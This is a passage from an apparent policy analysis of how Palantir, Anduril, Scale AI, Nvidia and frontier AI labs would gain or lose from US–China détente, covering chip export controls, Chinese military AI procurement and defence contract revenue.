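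Inspections and joint off-switches would go well beyond anything Trump and Xi have announced. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe the standoff as temporary and say that governments would have good reason to adopt verification while it lasted. They expect the threat of sabotage to make inspection acceptable, but it could easily make governments more resistant. A government that has found foreign hackers in its data centres may not want foreign inspectors there. Training runs also fail without sabotage, and a government might mistake a fault for an attack, so an incident channel would be more useful in such a standoff than it is now.

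### What China's military is buying

The evidence that China is pursuing military AI is strong. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 public requests for AI-related goods and services that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) issued in 2023 and 2024. The PLA asked for software to help commanders choose targets, sensors to find American ships and submarines, ways to counter American satellites, and tools to make deepfakes. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. A companion study, CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, counted 2,857 AI-related contract awards to 1,560 organisations in the same two years.

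Two House committees found that the PLA was also using commercial models such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen in cyber training exercises, and that it had sought servers able to run them for a command system, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). American labs have involuntarily contributed to China's military AI as well. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reported that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence.

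It is less clear how much of this works. Most of the requests that Probasco and colleagues read had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments, and none was for a major weapons system. Their sample excluded classified programmes, which could be larger. The Pentagon has an obvious interest in taking Chinese capabilities seriously, but it was also restrained in its *Report to Congress on Military and Security Developments* (2025). Its analysts judged that the AI features shown at China's main air show in 2024 were either aspirations or modest tools for narrow tasks. The unmanned systems that Chinese firms advertised generally still needed people to set their targets in advance, steer them or give them extensive instructions. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* analysed 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022 in which Chinese officers and engineers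 wrote about the obstacles themselves. All of this evidence is about two years old or more, however, and Chinese models have improved greatly since then.

The Department of War also wrote that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. A Washington defence consultancy estimates that China now spends more than the United States on military equipment of all kinds, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. Luckey's concern about Taiwan therefore has a solid basis even if Chinese military AI turns out to be mediocre.

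The evidence supports the defence technology firms' version of the threat better than the frontier labs'. It shows an army that wants drones, targeting software and cyber tools, but not a race to superintelligence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers as competing along other lines. Many of the PLA's requests are also responses to American strengths, and a Chinese general could read Karp's essay and conclude that China must not pause either. Probasco and her co-authors recommend that Washington invest in countermeasures and also talk to Beijing about the responsible use of AI in military decisions, although they doubt that either government would accept binding commitments.

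### Conviction and early losses

The founders' best reply to the charge of profiteering is that they chose defence when it was unpopular and unprofitable. In 2018 Google's employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and Palantir took on the work, according to Fortune. Karp complained in 2023 that many Silicon Valley engineers would write software to place advertisements but not to help the Marines. Palantir, founded in 2003, lost about $580 million in 2019 and did not make an annual profit until 2023. Luckey helped found Anduril in 2017, after selling his virtual-reality company, Oculus, to Facebook for at least $2 billion. Wang says he became interested in defence after a trip to China in 2018, when the country's progress in AI alarmed him.

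This history makes it unlikely that they invented their beliefs after the contracts arrived. The losses alone are weaker evidence, because venture-backed companies often lose money for years on purpose to build a product and win customers, and their founders own shares that become valuable if the market grows. An investor who puts $10 million into each of ten companies and loses everything on nine still doubles the total if the tenth grows twentyfold. Unpopularity can help such a bet by driving away strong competitors, as it did when Google left Maven.

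What the founders gave up is better evidence. Luckey could have lived comfortably without starting an arms company. Palantir told investors before its 2020 stock listing that it would not sell to the Chinese Communist Party. This probably lost it few sales, because Beijing was unlikely to buy software from a company backed by the CIA's venture fund. Karp openly says that Palantir "has a stake in this debate" and considers its interests and the country's "fundamentally aligned". If he is right, he has never had to choose between them, so his record cannot show which he would put first.

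Sincerity does not make an executive more likely to accept détente. A company that only wanted sales might drop its opposition in return for other contracts, whereas an executive who believed that an agreement would leave Taiwan vulnerable might oppose it regardless of the effect on business. But that executive should be open to evidence that China was keeping to the agreement.

### What the executives say would justify restraint

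Karp said in March 2026 that he would be "very in favor" of a complete pause if the United States had no adversaries, according to gentic.news' *Palantir CEO's Stark Warning* (2026), which relied on a commentator's social media post. Countries negotiate arms limits because they have adversaries, so no treaty could meet that condition. By September he was saying that being left behind was "probably the biggest danger now", according to IANS's *Being left behind in AI poses biggest risk to countries* (2026). Tech Times UK (2026) reported that he also attacked sweeping safety demands when others in the industry called for a slowdown.

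Karp has been more open to narrower limits. In a written statement to the Senate, he said that the country could not pause but that AI needed legislative, ethical and regulatory standards. In his 2023 essay, he called for barriers to stop AI programs from connecting themselves to power grids, military networks and air traffic control. The two governments could agree on such barriers without restricting most of what Palantir sells.

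Luckey has said that a person should always be responsible for what a weapon does. That principle would let his company's drones choose targets under a commander's authority. In his letter, Wang accepted tests for frontier models but not limits on how fast anyone could build them. In his 2026 interview, Sankar treated American hesitation as the problem and offered no condition for slowing down.

Of the five executives, Schmidt has gone furthest towards diplomacy. In *The Age of AI* (2021), he, Henry Kissinger and Daniel Huttenlocher urged the leaders of rival powers to talk regularly about the kinds of war they did not want to fight. The inspections he and Wang endorsed in 2025 are the most specific limits any of the five has supported in these writings and interviews. But he and his co-authors did not say what inspectors would have to find in China before the United States should slow its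 own work.

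## The case that the industry is divided by what each company sells

Rivalry with China has cost Nvidia billions of dollars in sales, while Palantir and Anduril can cite it when they ask the Pentagon for contracts. Some observers therefore doubt that the AI industry has a single interest in the rivalry, and expect a company's attitude to détente to depend on what it sells and to whom. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) described technology companies and Washington's China hawks as allies with different aims, since the hawks believe in a struggle between democracy and authoritarianism and the companies want customers. The dispute over chip exports is the best test of this view, because companies have publicly argued both sides for years.

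### What the controls restrict

The NSCAI recommended tighter controls on chipmaking machines in 2021, and the Biden administration's rules of October 2022 covered both machines and chips. The rules score each chip by its total processing performance, which is roughly how many trillion operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. Since October 2023, any data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more has needed a licence for export to China.

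Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay below that threshold. It scores only about 2,400, but its fast memory makes it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the Trump administration required an export licence for it too.

The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains that a seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance, or about 760 H200s. Sellers also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials feared middlemen might divert chips to China. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt, which could help American cloud companies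 against local ones.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent's Treasury was therefore leading the AI talks with Beijing while drafting chip restrictions.

### What Nvidia lost and regained

China, including Hong Kong, supplied 26 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2022, before the controls. Three years later the share was 13 per cent. Sales to China had risen from about $7 billion to $17 billion, but sales elsewhere had grown much faster.

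The H20 decision hurt Nvidia more. The company sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025, about a tenth of its revenue, and then took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, lobbied Trump in person, and in July the administration agreed to let sales resume. In August it asked for 15 per cent of the proceeds. By then Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. According to Phenomenal World, the remark angered Chinese officials, who told companies not to buy the chip. In the quarter to October 2025 the H20 brought Nvidia about $50 million, less than 0.1 per cent of its revenue.

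Sales of the more powerful H200 followed a similar course. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the government began reviewing applications case by case. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that this followed months of lobbying by Huang. It also reported that Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and applied a 25 per cent tariff as the chips passed through the United States. But Beijing restricted imports. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached China. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August.

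In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China, 2 per cent of its reported total revenue of $115.8 billion. AsiaOne carried a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. If that is right, Nvidia cannot have counted most of them in the $2.4 billion, because that sum would buy fewer than 100,000 at an assumed $25,000 each.

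On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no plans to resume. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, gave no reason. Huang had resigned the week before over allegations that included an affair with a suspected Chinese spy. *Would Jensen Huang’s fall dent China’s AI ambitions?* (Ng, 2026) reports that China called the spy claims "purely unsubstantiated". Huang was chief executive again by the end of the month, when Nvidia announced a larger export-control programme, according to *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026). The halt coincided with scandal, new rules and Chinese reluctance to buy, so it is weak evidence of whether Nvidia still wants the market.

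Congress may close part of that market by law. Nvidia and its rival AMD had lobbied the White House to remove or soften chip restrictions in the annual defence bill, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip bills to the defence bill. One would ban sales of chips as powerful as Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The administration already withholds those chips, but the ban would stop Trump from offering them to Xi as part of a deal.

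Direct sales understate what Nvidia earns from Chinese demand, because Chinese companies also rent its chips abroad and buy smuggled ones. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. The investment bank Jefferies expects the November rule to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). That would be 10 to 14 per cent of the current annual rate. Kress replied that a backlog of orders for newer chips would protect total revenue. If she is right, easier trade would be worth less to Nvidia than the size of the Chinese market suggests, at least while Nvidia can sell all its chips to other buyers.

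### Rival plans for beating China

The sharpest early dispute was over chip sales to the rest of the world. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, had urged the government not to issue it, warning that arbitrary limits would hand foreign markets to competitors. Nvidia said the rule would squander America's technological lead.

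Anthropic supported the rule that April and asked for parts of it to be tightened. It cited cases of smugglers hiding chips in fake pregnancy bumps or packing them with live lobsters. Nvidia answered that American firms should innovate instead of telling "tall tales". Morrison Foerster notes that the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments.

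The same companies then made arguments about China itself. Huang argues that China will get AI chips from someone, so it should depend on American ones. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country", Technopolis News reported. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, made a milder version of the argument at a Washington conference in September 2025. She accepted controls on the most advanced chips but wanted the world to build on American technology. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, said at the same conference that he measured success by market share.

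Amodei told the same conference that selling the chips was "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*. In an interview at Davos in January 2026, he compared it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reported. Anthropic's fullest argument is its head of national security's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). Chhabra said China had more electricity, science graduates and factories than the United States, and lagged meaningfully only in computing power. He said the best American chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and American designers' output was probably about a hundred times larger. He concluded that Washington should refuse to sell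 the H200 or anything close to Blackwell.

The companies all said they wanted the United States to win the AI race, but they disagreed about whether it would win by selling chips to China or by withholding them. Axios called the race "an all-purpose card to play" in AI policy, useful for almost any position.

Each side's policy also suited its business. Nvidia and AMD wanted customers, while Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and also needs scarce chips. In November 2025 Microsoft endorsed the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would make chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon supported it too. Both companies buy huge numbers of Nvidia's chips. The council they belong to had opposed limits on chip sales to other countries, where its members wanted to build data centres.

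Business models do not fully explain the companies' positions. OpenAI sells much the same product as Anthropic, yet Altman told reporters in August 2025 that he doubted export controls would work. That September, Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that were majority-owned by Chinese ones, which one of its executives told the Financial Times would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Accepting that loss suggests conviction, although the restriction also kept Claude away from competitors that might copy it; Chhabra complained of Chinese labs that train their models to mimic American ones.

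Beijing was willing to turn away the H20 and H200, both good chips, to avoid depending on them, which is evidence against Huang's argument. The evidence for Anthropic's position is mixed. Technopolis News reported that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips. If so, Chinese labs need American hardware, as Anthropic says, but the controls have often failed to keep it from them.

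### The open-weight letter

The alliances changed when the government considered restricting models instead of chips. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies signed a public letter about open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Many in Washington expected the Trump administration to restrict such models, both for security reasons and because Chinese ones were becoming popular. In *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, Chow (2026) reported that the signers asked the administration to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". They wanted the United States to build its own strong open ecosystem in a field that China dominates.

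Palantir and Nvidia both had reasons to sign, although Palantir refuses to sell to the Chinese Communist Party and Nvidia had spent years trying to sell to Chinese companies. Palantir builds its software around other companies' models, so it benefits when good models are cheap and its customers can run them on their own secure networks. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and it has since agreed to buy Hugging Face, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Meta has given away models for years to weaken competitors that charge for theirs. A company that sells access to a closed model has less reason to defend free alternatives. The signers also invoked competition with China, but they did so to oppose a restriction that its supporters justified partly as a defence against Chinese models.

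### Who would gain or lose from each form of détente

The table below applies the same reasoning to the five forms of détente. Its entries are inferences from business models, not the companies' stated positions. They cover an agreement's direct effect and exclude any later change in military budgets.

| Company | Talks and incident notification | Bans on particular uses | Limits on military AI | Testing, speed limits or a pause | Easier trade in chips and models |
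|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir | Little effect: it trains no frontier models | Little effect: it sells nothing of the kind | Loss: its targeting software is worth less if people must approve every step | Little effect: it can keep building on existing models | Little effect: it does not seek Chinese government customers |
| Anduril | Little effect: its products are not frontier models | Little effect: it makes conventional weapons | Loss: drones that wait for approval are worth less | Little effect: drones run on small models | Little effect: it sells to the US and its allies |
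| Scale AI | Little effect: its customers would do the reporting | Gain: labs would need more safety testing | Loss: the Pentagon might order less data and testing | Loss: labs would order less training data, despite more testing | Little effect: its main customers are American |
| OpenAI | Little effect: some disclosure and embarrassment | Little effect: it already screens for weapons requests | Little effect: consumers and businesses pay most of its bills | Loss: new models bring in subscribers | Loss: Chinese rivals would have better chips |
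| Anthropic | Little effect: some disclosure and embarrassment | Little effect: it already screens for weapons requests | Little effect: businesses and programmers pay most of its bills | Loss: customers pay for the strongest model | Loss: Chinese rivals would have better chips |
| Google DeepMind | Little effect: some disclosure and embarrassment | Little effect: it already screens for weapons requests | Little effect: Google lives mainly on advertising | Loss: cloud sales would grow more slowly | Loss: Chinese rivals would have better chips |
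| Meta | Little effect: some disclosure and embarrassment | Loss: it cannot supervise models that people download | Little effect: advertisers supply its income | Little effect: advertisers supply its income | Little effect: China blocks its main apps |
| xAI | Little effect: some disclosure and embarrassment | Little effect: the cost is safeguards | Little effect: satellite launches would continue | Loss: it needs stronger models to win customers from larger labs | Loss: cheap Chinese models would improve |
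| Nvidia | Little effect: it runs few models for the public | Little effect: hardly any chips serve these uses | Little effect: weapons use few of its chips | Loss: labs would need fewer new chips | Gain: it could sell to China again |

No form of détente would hurt all nine companies. Talks would hurt none of them, and limits on military AI would mainly hurt the three that have built much of their business around the Pentagon. Only easier trade would help one company by harming others. A company may also support an agreement that costs it money, as Anthropic's rule on Chinese-owned customers shows. The table is therefore a better guide to where pressure would come from than to how any executive would act.

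### Chinese companies that benefit from the controls

China's companies are divided too. Huawei, which the United States put on a trade blacklist in 2019, designs AI chips called Ascend and sells them to the kind of customer Nvidia has lost. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer, increased its revenue more than fortyfold in the first half of 2025, to about $400 million. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that domestic chips had come to dominate the Chinese market by August 2026. An agreement that let Nvidia back in would give these companies a stronger competitor.

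Chinese AI developers, unlike Chinese chipmakers, want access to American chips. Reuters found more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects designed around restricted Nvidia chips, according to AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance train models that compete with American ones and would rather use better hardware. So far Beijing has mostly favoured the chipmakers, by restricting imports of Nvidia's H200.

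This seems to contradict Xi's request for looser controls when he came to Washington in September, but the controls cover chipmaking machines as well as chips. Chhabra testified that China struggles to make advanced chips at scale because it cannot buy the best machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces. Huawei would gain if Washington relaxed the rules on machines and lose if it relaxed only the rules on finished chips. A trade deal that pleased Nvidia might therefore disappoint Huawei, the Chinese company with the most at stake, and Beijing might ask for machines that neither Washington nor the Dutch government wants sold to China.

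### Whether the companies could still unite against limits on development

Companies that disagree over trade could still unite against a slowdown. Competitors often lobby together against a rule that would shrink their whole market. Six of the nine companies in the table would lose from limits on frontier development, including Nvidia and Anthropic, the main opponents in the dispute over chips.

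Nvidia's figures make this objection serious. A slowdown that cut its data-centre sales by a tenth would cost it almost $11 billion a quarter, more than four times what it earned from licensed chips in China in its best quarter for the H200. Its supply commitments have also risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer. These would be a heavy burden if demand fell. Nvidia could favour détente in trade but oppose it in AI development, and in September 2026 it dissented when others in the industry proposed a slowdown.

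The labs are less likely to act together, because a limit would affect them differently depending on its wording. Compulsory testing could protect the leading labs from smaller competitors. A cap on computing power for training would hurt whichever company had planned the largest training run, while a ban on releasing powerful open-weight models would burden Meta but not Anthropic. Each lab could also accept a delay more easily if it knew its rivals would be delayed too, whereas Nvidia would sell fewer chips.

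But opposition does not require a united industry. According to Olson's theory, a company will pay for a campaign alone if its own stake is large enough. Nvidia could easily afford such a campaign, having spent $28.1 billion on share buybacks and dividends in the quarter to October 2026.

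## How much defence technology revenue depends on rivalry with China

Limits on military AI would threaten Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI more than the other companies. How much they could lose depends on how much of their revenue comes from preparing for a war with China, which none of them reports. Any estimate has to start from their contracts and accounts, which are easy to misread.

### Ceilings, obligations, revenue and valuation

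Headlines about military contracts usually give the ceiling, the most the government may pay. The obligation, the money the government has legally committed, is often far smaller. The company records revenue later, as it delivers the work. Its valuation depends on what investors expect it to earn over many years, including from contracts it has not yet won.

The four figures differ widely for the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, phone locations and other data to help commanders choose targets. The contract's ceiling rose from $480 million in 2024 to $1,275 million in 2025. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, a study for the Brennan Center for Justice at New York University, found that the Pentagon had obligated $293 million, or 23 per cent of the 2025 ceiling. Palantir does not publish revenue for single contracts, but if the Pentagon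 spent the whole ceiling evenly over five years, the company would record about $255 million a year, 3 per cent of the revenue it expects in 2026. Investors valued Palantir at $430 billion in November 2026, more than 300 times the contract's ceiling.

Ceilings mislead most when a contract is new or very broad. In July 2025 the Army merged 75 Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years, but Toh and Ayoub list only $71 million of obligations under it. Anduril took over an augmented-reality headset contract with a $22 billion ceiling after Microsoft failed to produce an effective prototype. They list $139 million of obligations for Anduril. The gap can be very small on older contracts. For example, Palantir has received $550 million of a possible $571 million for an Army logistics platform.

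Toh and Ayoub give both the ceiling and the amount obligated for 11 Palantir contracts and eight Anduril contracts. Obligations total about 12 per cent of the ceilings for Palantir and 8 per cent for Anduril. They also estimate that AI-related military programmes could cost more than $75 billion, but one of their examples is the $22 billion headset contract, so the estimate depends partly on money the Pentagon may never spend.

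The government can usually leave the rest of a contract's ceiling unspent without cancelling anything. If relations with China improved, a company could therefore miss out on orders that it had hoped for but never counted as revenue, and the loss would appear in its valuation before it appeared in its sales.

### What the three companies earn

Palantir's revenue was $2.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 96 per cent more than a year earlier. Gerut (2026), in *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*, reported that US government agencies paid $953 million of it, or 41 per cent, the same share as a year earlier. American businesses paid $984 million, up 148 per cent, and overtook the US government for the first time. The remaining 16 per cent came from abroad, according to 6ix's *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Palantir expected revenue of about $8.53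 billion for the whole year.

Governments in the US and abroad provided 54 per cent of Palantir's 2025 revenue, according to its *Form 10-K*, the company's annual report to American regulators. The US government alone paid about $1.9 billion of the $4.5 billion total, or 41 per cent. Its payments rose by 55 per cent that year, according to Quartr's *Palantir Technologies (PLTR) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026).

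Some of this money comes from civilian agencies, such as those responsible for immigration and health. Toh and Ayoub put Palantir's defence revenue at $903 million in fiscal year 2025, about half of its US government revenue. The figure comes from public procurement records, which leave out much classified spending, and covers a fiscal year that ends in September. The US military therefore probably supplies between a fifth and two-fifths of Palantir's revenue.

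Anduril depends much more on armed forces. It doubled its revenue to $2.2 billion in 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Anduril hauls in $5B for Series H round* (2026). The Series H round, in May 2026, valued the company at $61 billion, twice its value a year earlier. Weinberg reported in *Anduril Forecasts More Than $4 Billion in Sales, $1 Billion in Losses* that Anduril had told prospective investors to expect revenue of about $4.3 billion and an operating loss of $1.2 billion in 2026. Toh and Ayoub found $912 million of defence revenue for fiscal year 2025, less than half of the company's own total for calendar year 2025. Border surveillance, sales to allies, classified work and the difference in dates could all contribute to the gap.

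Scale AI is private and publishes no accounts. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that the company had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and hoped for $2 billion in 2025. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of the company, which valued it at about $29 billion, roughly double its 2024 valuation. The deal drove customers away. Google had planned to pay Scale AI about $200 million that year, according to Reuters, but did not want to share its research plans with a company that Meta partly owned. OpenAI also wound down its work with Scale AI. In July Scale AI dismissed 14 per cent of its staff. It is unclear how much revenue the company lost.

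Scale AI's military work was small by comparison. Toh and Ayoub found that the Army had obligated $106 million since 2020 for data labelling, which means tagging images and text so that an AI model can learn from them. That is about $20 million a year, or 2 per cent of the company's revenue in 2024. A contract to test language models for the Defense Logistics Agency had brought in another $5 million. Losing Google probably cost the company more than losing the Army would have, even if it has other contracts that the public records miss.

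### How fast the sector is growing

Toh and Ayoub compared the 100 contractors with the highest defence revenues in 2025. Anduril had grown fastest since 2016, at a median of 143 per cent a year, and Palantir came fifth, at 54 per cent. This method favours companies that grew quickly, because a contractor that stayed small could not be among the top 100. It also favours late starters, which grow from a small base. Anduril had only $27 million of defence revenue in 2019 and could double that with a few orders.

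A second comparison partly avoids these problems. Toh and Ayoub compared Palantir and Anduril each with the 20 contractors closest to it in size in the year it first passed $10 million in annual defence revenue. Both companies then grew much faster than their peers, but they are still small beside the older contractors. Lockheed Martin received $76 billion in fiscal year 2025, about 40 times as much as the two together.

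In *The rise of the military-technology complex*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the journalist Bernice Yeung counted more than $5.8 billion that the Pentagon had earmarked for nine AI companies in one fiscal year. Each company had recently received an award from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office or owned a large stake in a company that had. The count excludes unused contract ceilings, so it measures business better than most headline figures do. The total was only about 0.6 per cent of a Pentagon budget of nearly $1 trillion.

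The $5.8 billion is a poor measure of any one company's dependence on rivalry with China, because Yeung gives a joint total and does not divide it by purpose. Her selection rule also includes large companies, such as Google, that earn most of their money elsewhere. Public databases are also incomplete. The Pentagon increasingly buys technology through "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many contracting rules. It signed 7,400 of them in 2024, worth $18 billion, and Yeung reports that USAspending, the main public database of federal contracts, does not show them.

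### What the programmes are for

The table sorts some contracts from Toh and Ayoub's list by how closely they relate to China. The amounts come from that list, and the last column is an inference from what each product does.

| Contract | Obligated | Ceiling | Connection to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril: autonomous underwater vehicles | $138 million | $171 million | Strong: they suit the long distances of the Pacific |
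| Palantir: Maven Smart System | $293 million | $1,275 million | Partial: commanders can use it in any war |
| Palantir: Army-wide software agreement | $71 million | $10,000 million | Partial: it covers most of what the Army buys from Palantir |
| Anduril: soldiers' headsets | $139 million | $22,000 million | Partial: they are for ground combat anywhere |
| Scale AI: data labelling for the Army | $106 million | $110 million | Partial: the data can train many kinds of system |
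| Palantir: Army logistics and readiness data | $550 million | $571 million | Weak: the Army needs it in peacetime too |
| Anduril: drone defences for special forces | $906 million | $968 million | Weak: they stop small drones and jam roadside bombs |
| Anduril: border surveillance towers | $862 million | $2,000 million | None: they watch the US border with Mexico |
| Palantir: immigration case management | $139 million | $159 million | None: immigration officers use it |

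Border towers and drone defences for special forces make up 78 per cent of the obligations that Toh and Ayoub list for Anduril. This suggests that the company has so far earned more from work aimed at migrants, militias and cheap drones than from work aimed at a possible war over Taiwan. But the list covers only notable contracts and omits some of the programmes most closely tied to China.

One of those is the Air Force's plan for collaborative combat aircraft, drones that fly alongside piloted fighters. The Air Force expects to spend $8.9 billion on them between 2025 and 2029, though Anduril will share that money with other companies. Frank Kendall, who led the Air Force when the programme took shape, gave his priorities as "China, China, China". Another is Replicator, which the Biden administration started in 2023 to produce thousands of cheap drones. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence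 secretary, presented it as a way to overcome China's advantage in the number of ships, missiles and troops. Anduril won work under both programmes in 2024, so its future revenue depends more on rivalry with China than its past revenue did.

Scale AI's Thunderforge project uses language models to help officers plan operations. Its first users were to be the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and for Europe, so the project was not only about China.

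Palantir's military products are even less specific to China. Toh and Ayoub report that American forces have used tools developed under Maven to find targets in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine. Palantir says in its annual report that recent crises, including global conflicts, have persuaded customers to buy ready-made software instead of taking months or years to write their own. Wars in Europe and the Middle East can therefore help its sales as much as tension in the Pacific. Drone makers also benefit from these wars. According to Toh and Ayoub, the war in Ukraine partly inspired the Pentagon's spending on drones, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered the Army to put drones in every division.

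A US–China agreement, such as a limit on military AI, would also not bind some of the companies' customers. Australia's navy, for example, has bought large underwater drones from Anduril, chiefly because it worries about China's growing fleet. Australia might want more drones if it thought the US was pulling back.

Palantir's commercial sales have almost no direct connection to China. On the November call, its executives described a hospital that wanted to keep patient data on its own machines, a builder that used AI to draft subcontracts, and an industrial materials company that went from a trial of nearly $3 million to a $29 million-a-year agreement.

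### What a large cut would cost

Palantir's accounts are detailed enough for a rough calculation of what it would lose if Washington halved its spending on China. It needs three assumptions:

1. US agencies supply 41 per cent of Palantir's revenue, as they did in the third quarter of 2026.
2. A quarter of that money pays for work specific to China. This is a guess, since Palantir publishes no such figure.
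3. Washington cuts that work by half and spends none of the savings on other Palantir products.

The loss would be 0.41 × 0.25 × 0.5, or about 5 per cent of revenue. On expected sales of $8.53 billion, that is roughly $440 million a year, or $110 million a quarter. Palantir expected its revenue to rise by three times that quarterly amount between the third and fourth quarters of 2026. The second assumption matters most, because if all its US government revenue depended on China, the same cut would cost 20 per cent of revenue, or about $1.7 billion a year.

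Anduril would suffer more. If 80 per cent of its revenue comes from the US military, and half of that comes from work related to China, halving the China work would cost it 20 per cent of its revenue, or about $860 million of the $4.3 billion it forecast for 2026. If it could cut costs by only half that amount, its operating loss would grow from $1.2 billion to more than $1.6 billion.

Palantir could move its engineers to commercial work, since it sells much the same software to hospitals and manufacturers as to armies. Anduril has less room to adapt, because it is spending its investors' money on weapons factories, including a large one in Ohio, and there is little civilian market for its autonomous fighter. Its valuation is about 14 times its expected revenue for 2026, which makes sense only if orders keep growing. An agreement that stopped one large future programme could damage Anduril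 even if the Pentagon honoured every contract it had already signed.

Both calculations assume a much larger change than anything Trump and Xi have discussed in public. They also assume that the Pentagon would not spend the money on something else, though it often does.

### The fall in Palantir's shares in February 2025

Share prices are another way to measure the stake, because investors react to a possible cut long before it shows up in a company's accounts. There were two tests of this within a week in February 2025.

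On 13 February Trump told reporters that he wanted to meet Xi and Putin and propose that all three countries halve their military budgets. The proposal was close to the détente that critics expect arms makers to fear. Shares in Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics fell that day. Palantir's investors seemed less worried, as its shares closed at a record high on 18 February.

The next day The Washington Post reported that Hegseth had told the armed services to plan cuts of 8 per cent a year for five years, which would shrink the budget by about a third. Palantir's shares fell by 10 per cent that day and by almost a fifth within three days. The first day's fall cut the company's market value by roughly $29 billion, about 15 times what the US government paid it in 2025.

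Palantir's fall after the budget report is weak evidence that investors regard military spending as vital to the company. They had also just learned that Karp planned to sell up to ten million of his own shares, worth more than $1 billion. The share price had risen by about two-thirds since the start of the year, so many investors had profits to take and any bad news could have prompted them to sell. The fall is also hard to reconcile with the rise after Trump's remark, which raised the possibility of a larger cut.

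The report was also less threatening than it sounded. Pentagon officials said they wanted to move money to Trump's priorities, and Hegseth's memo exempted 17 categories of spending, including collaborative combat aircraft, attack drones and defences against small drones, all of which Anduril sells. The military budget then rose by more than 13 per cent in fiscal year 2026, to $1 trillion. Anduril and Scale AI were private, so they had no daily share price to compare with Palantir's.

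Palantir's shares move a good deal for reasons unrelated to defence. When the company announced record growth in November 2026, they rose by 1.5 per cent and then dropped by 3.6 per cent in after-hours trading, Gerut reported. Investors had been selling technology shares because they doubted that spending on AI would pay off. A convincing study would need to cover many announcements about arms limits or talks with China, and subtract the wider market's movement on each day.

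### Which agreements would reduce these sales

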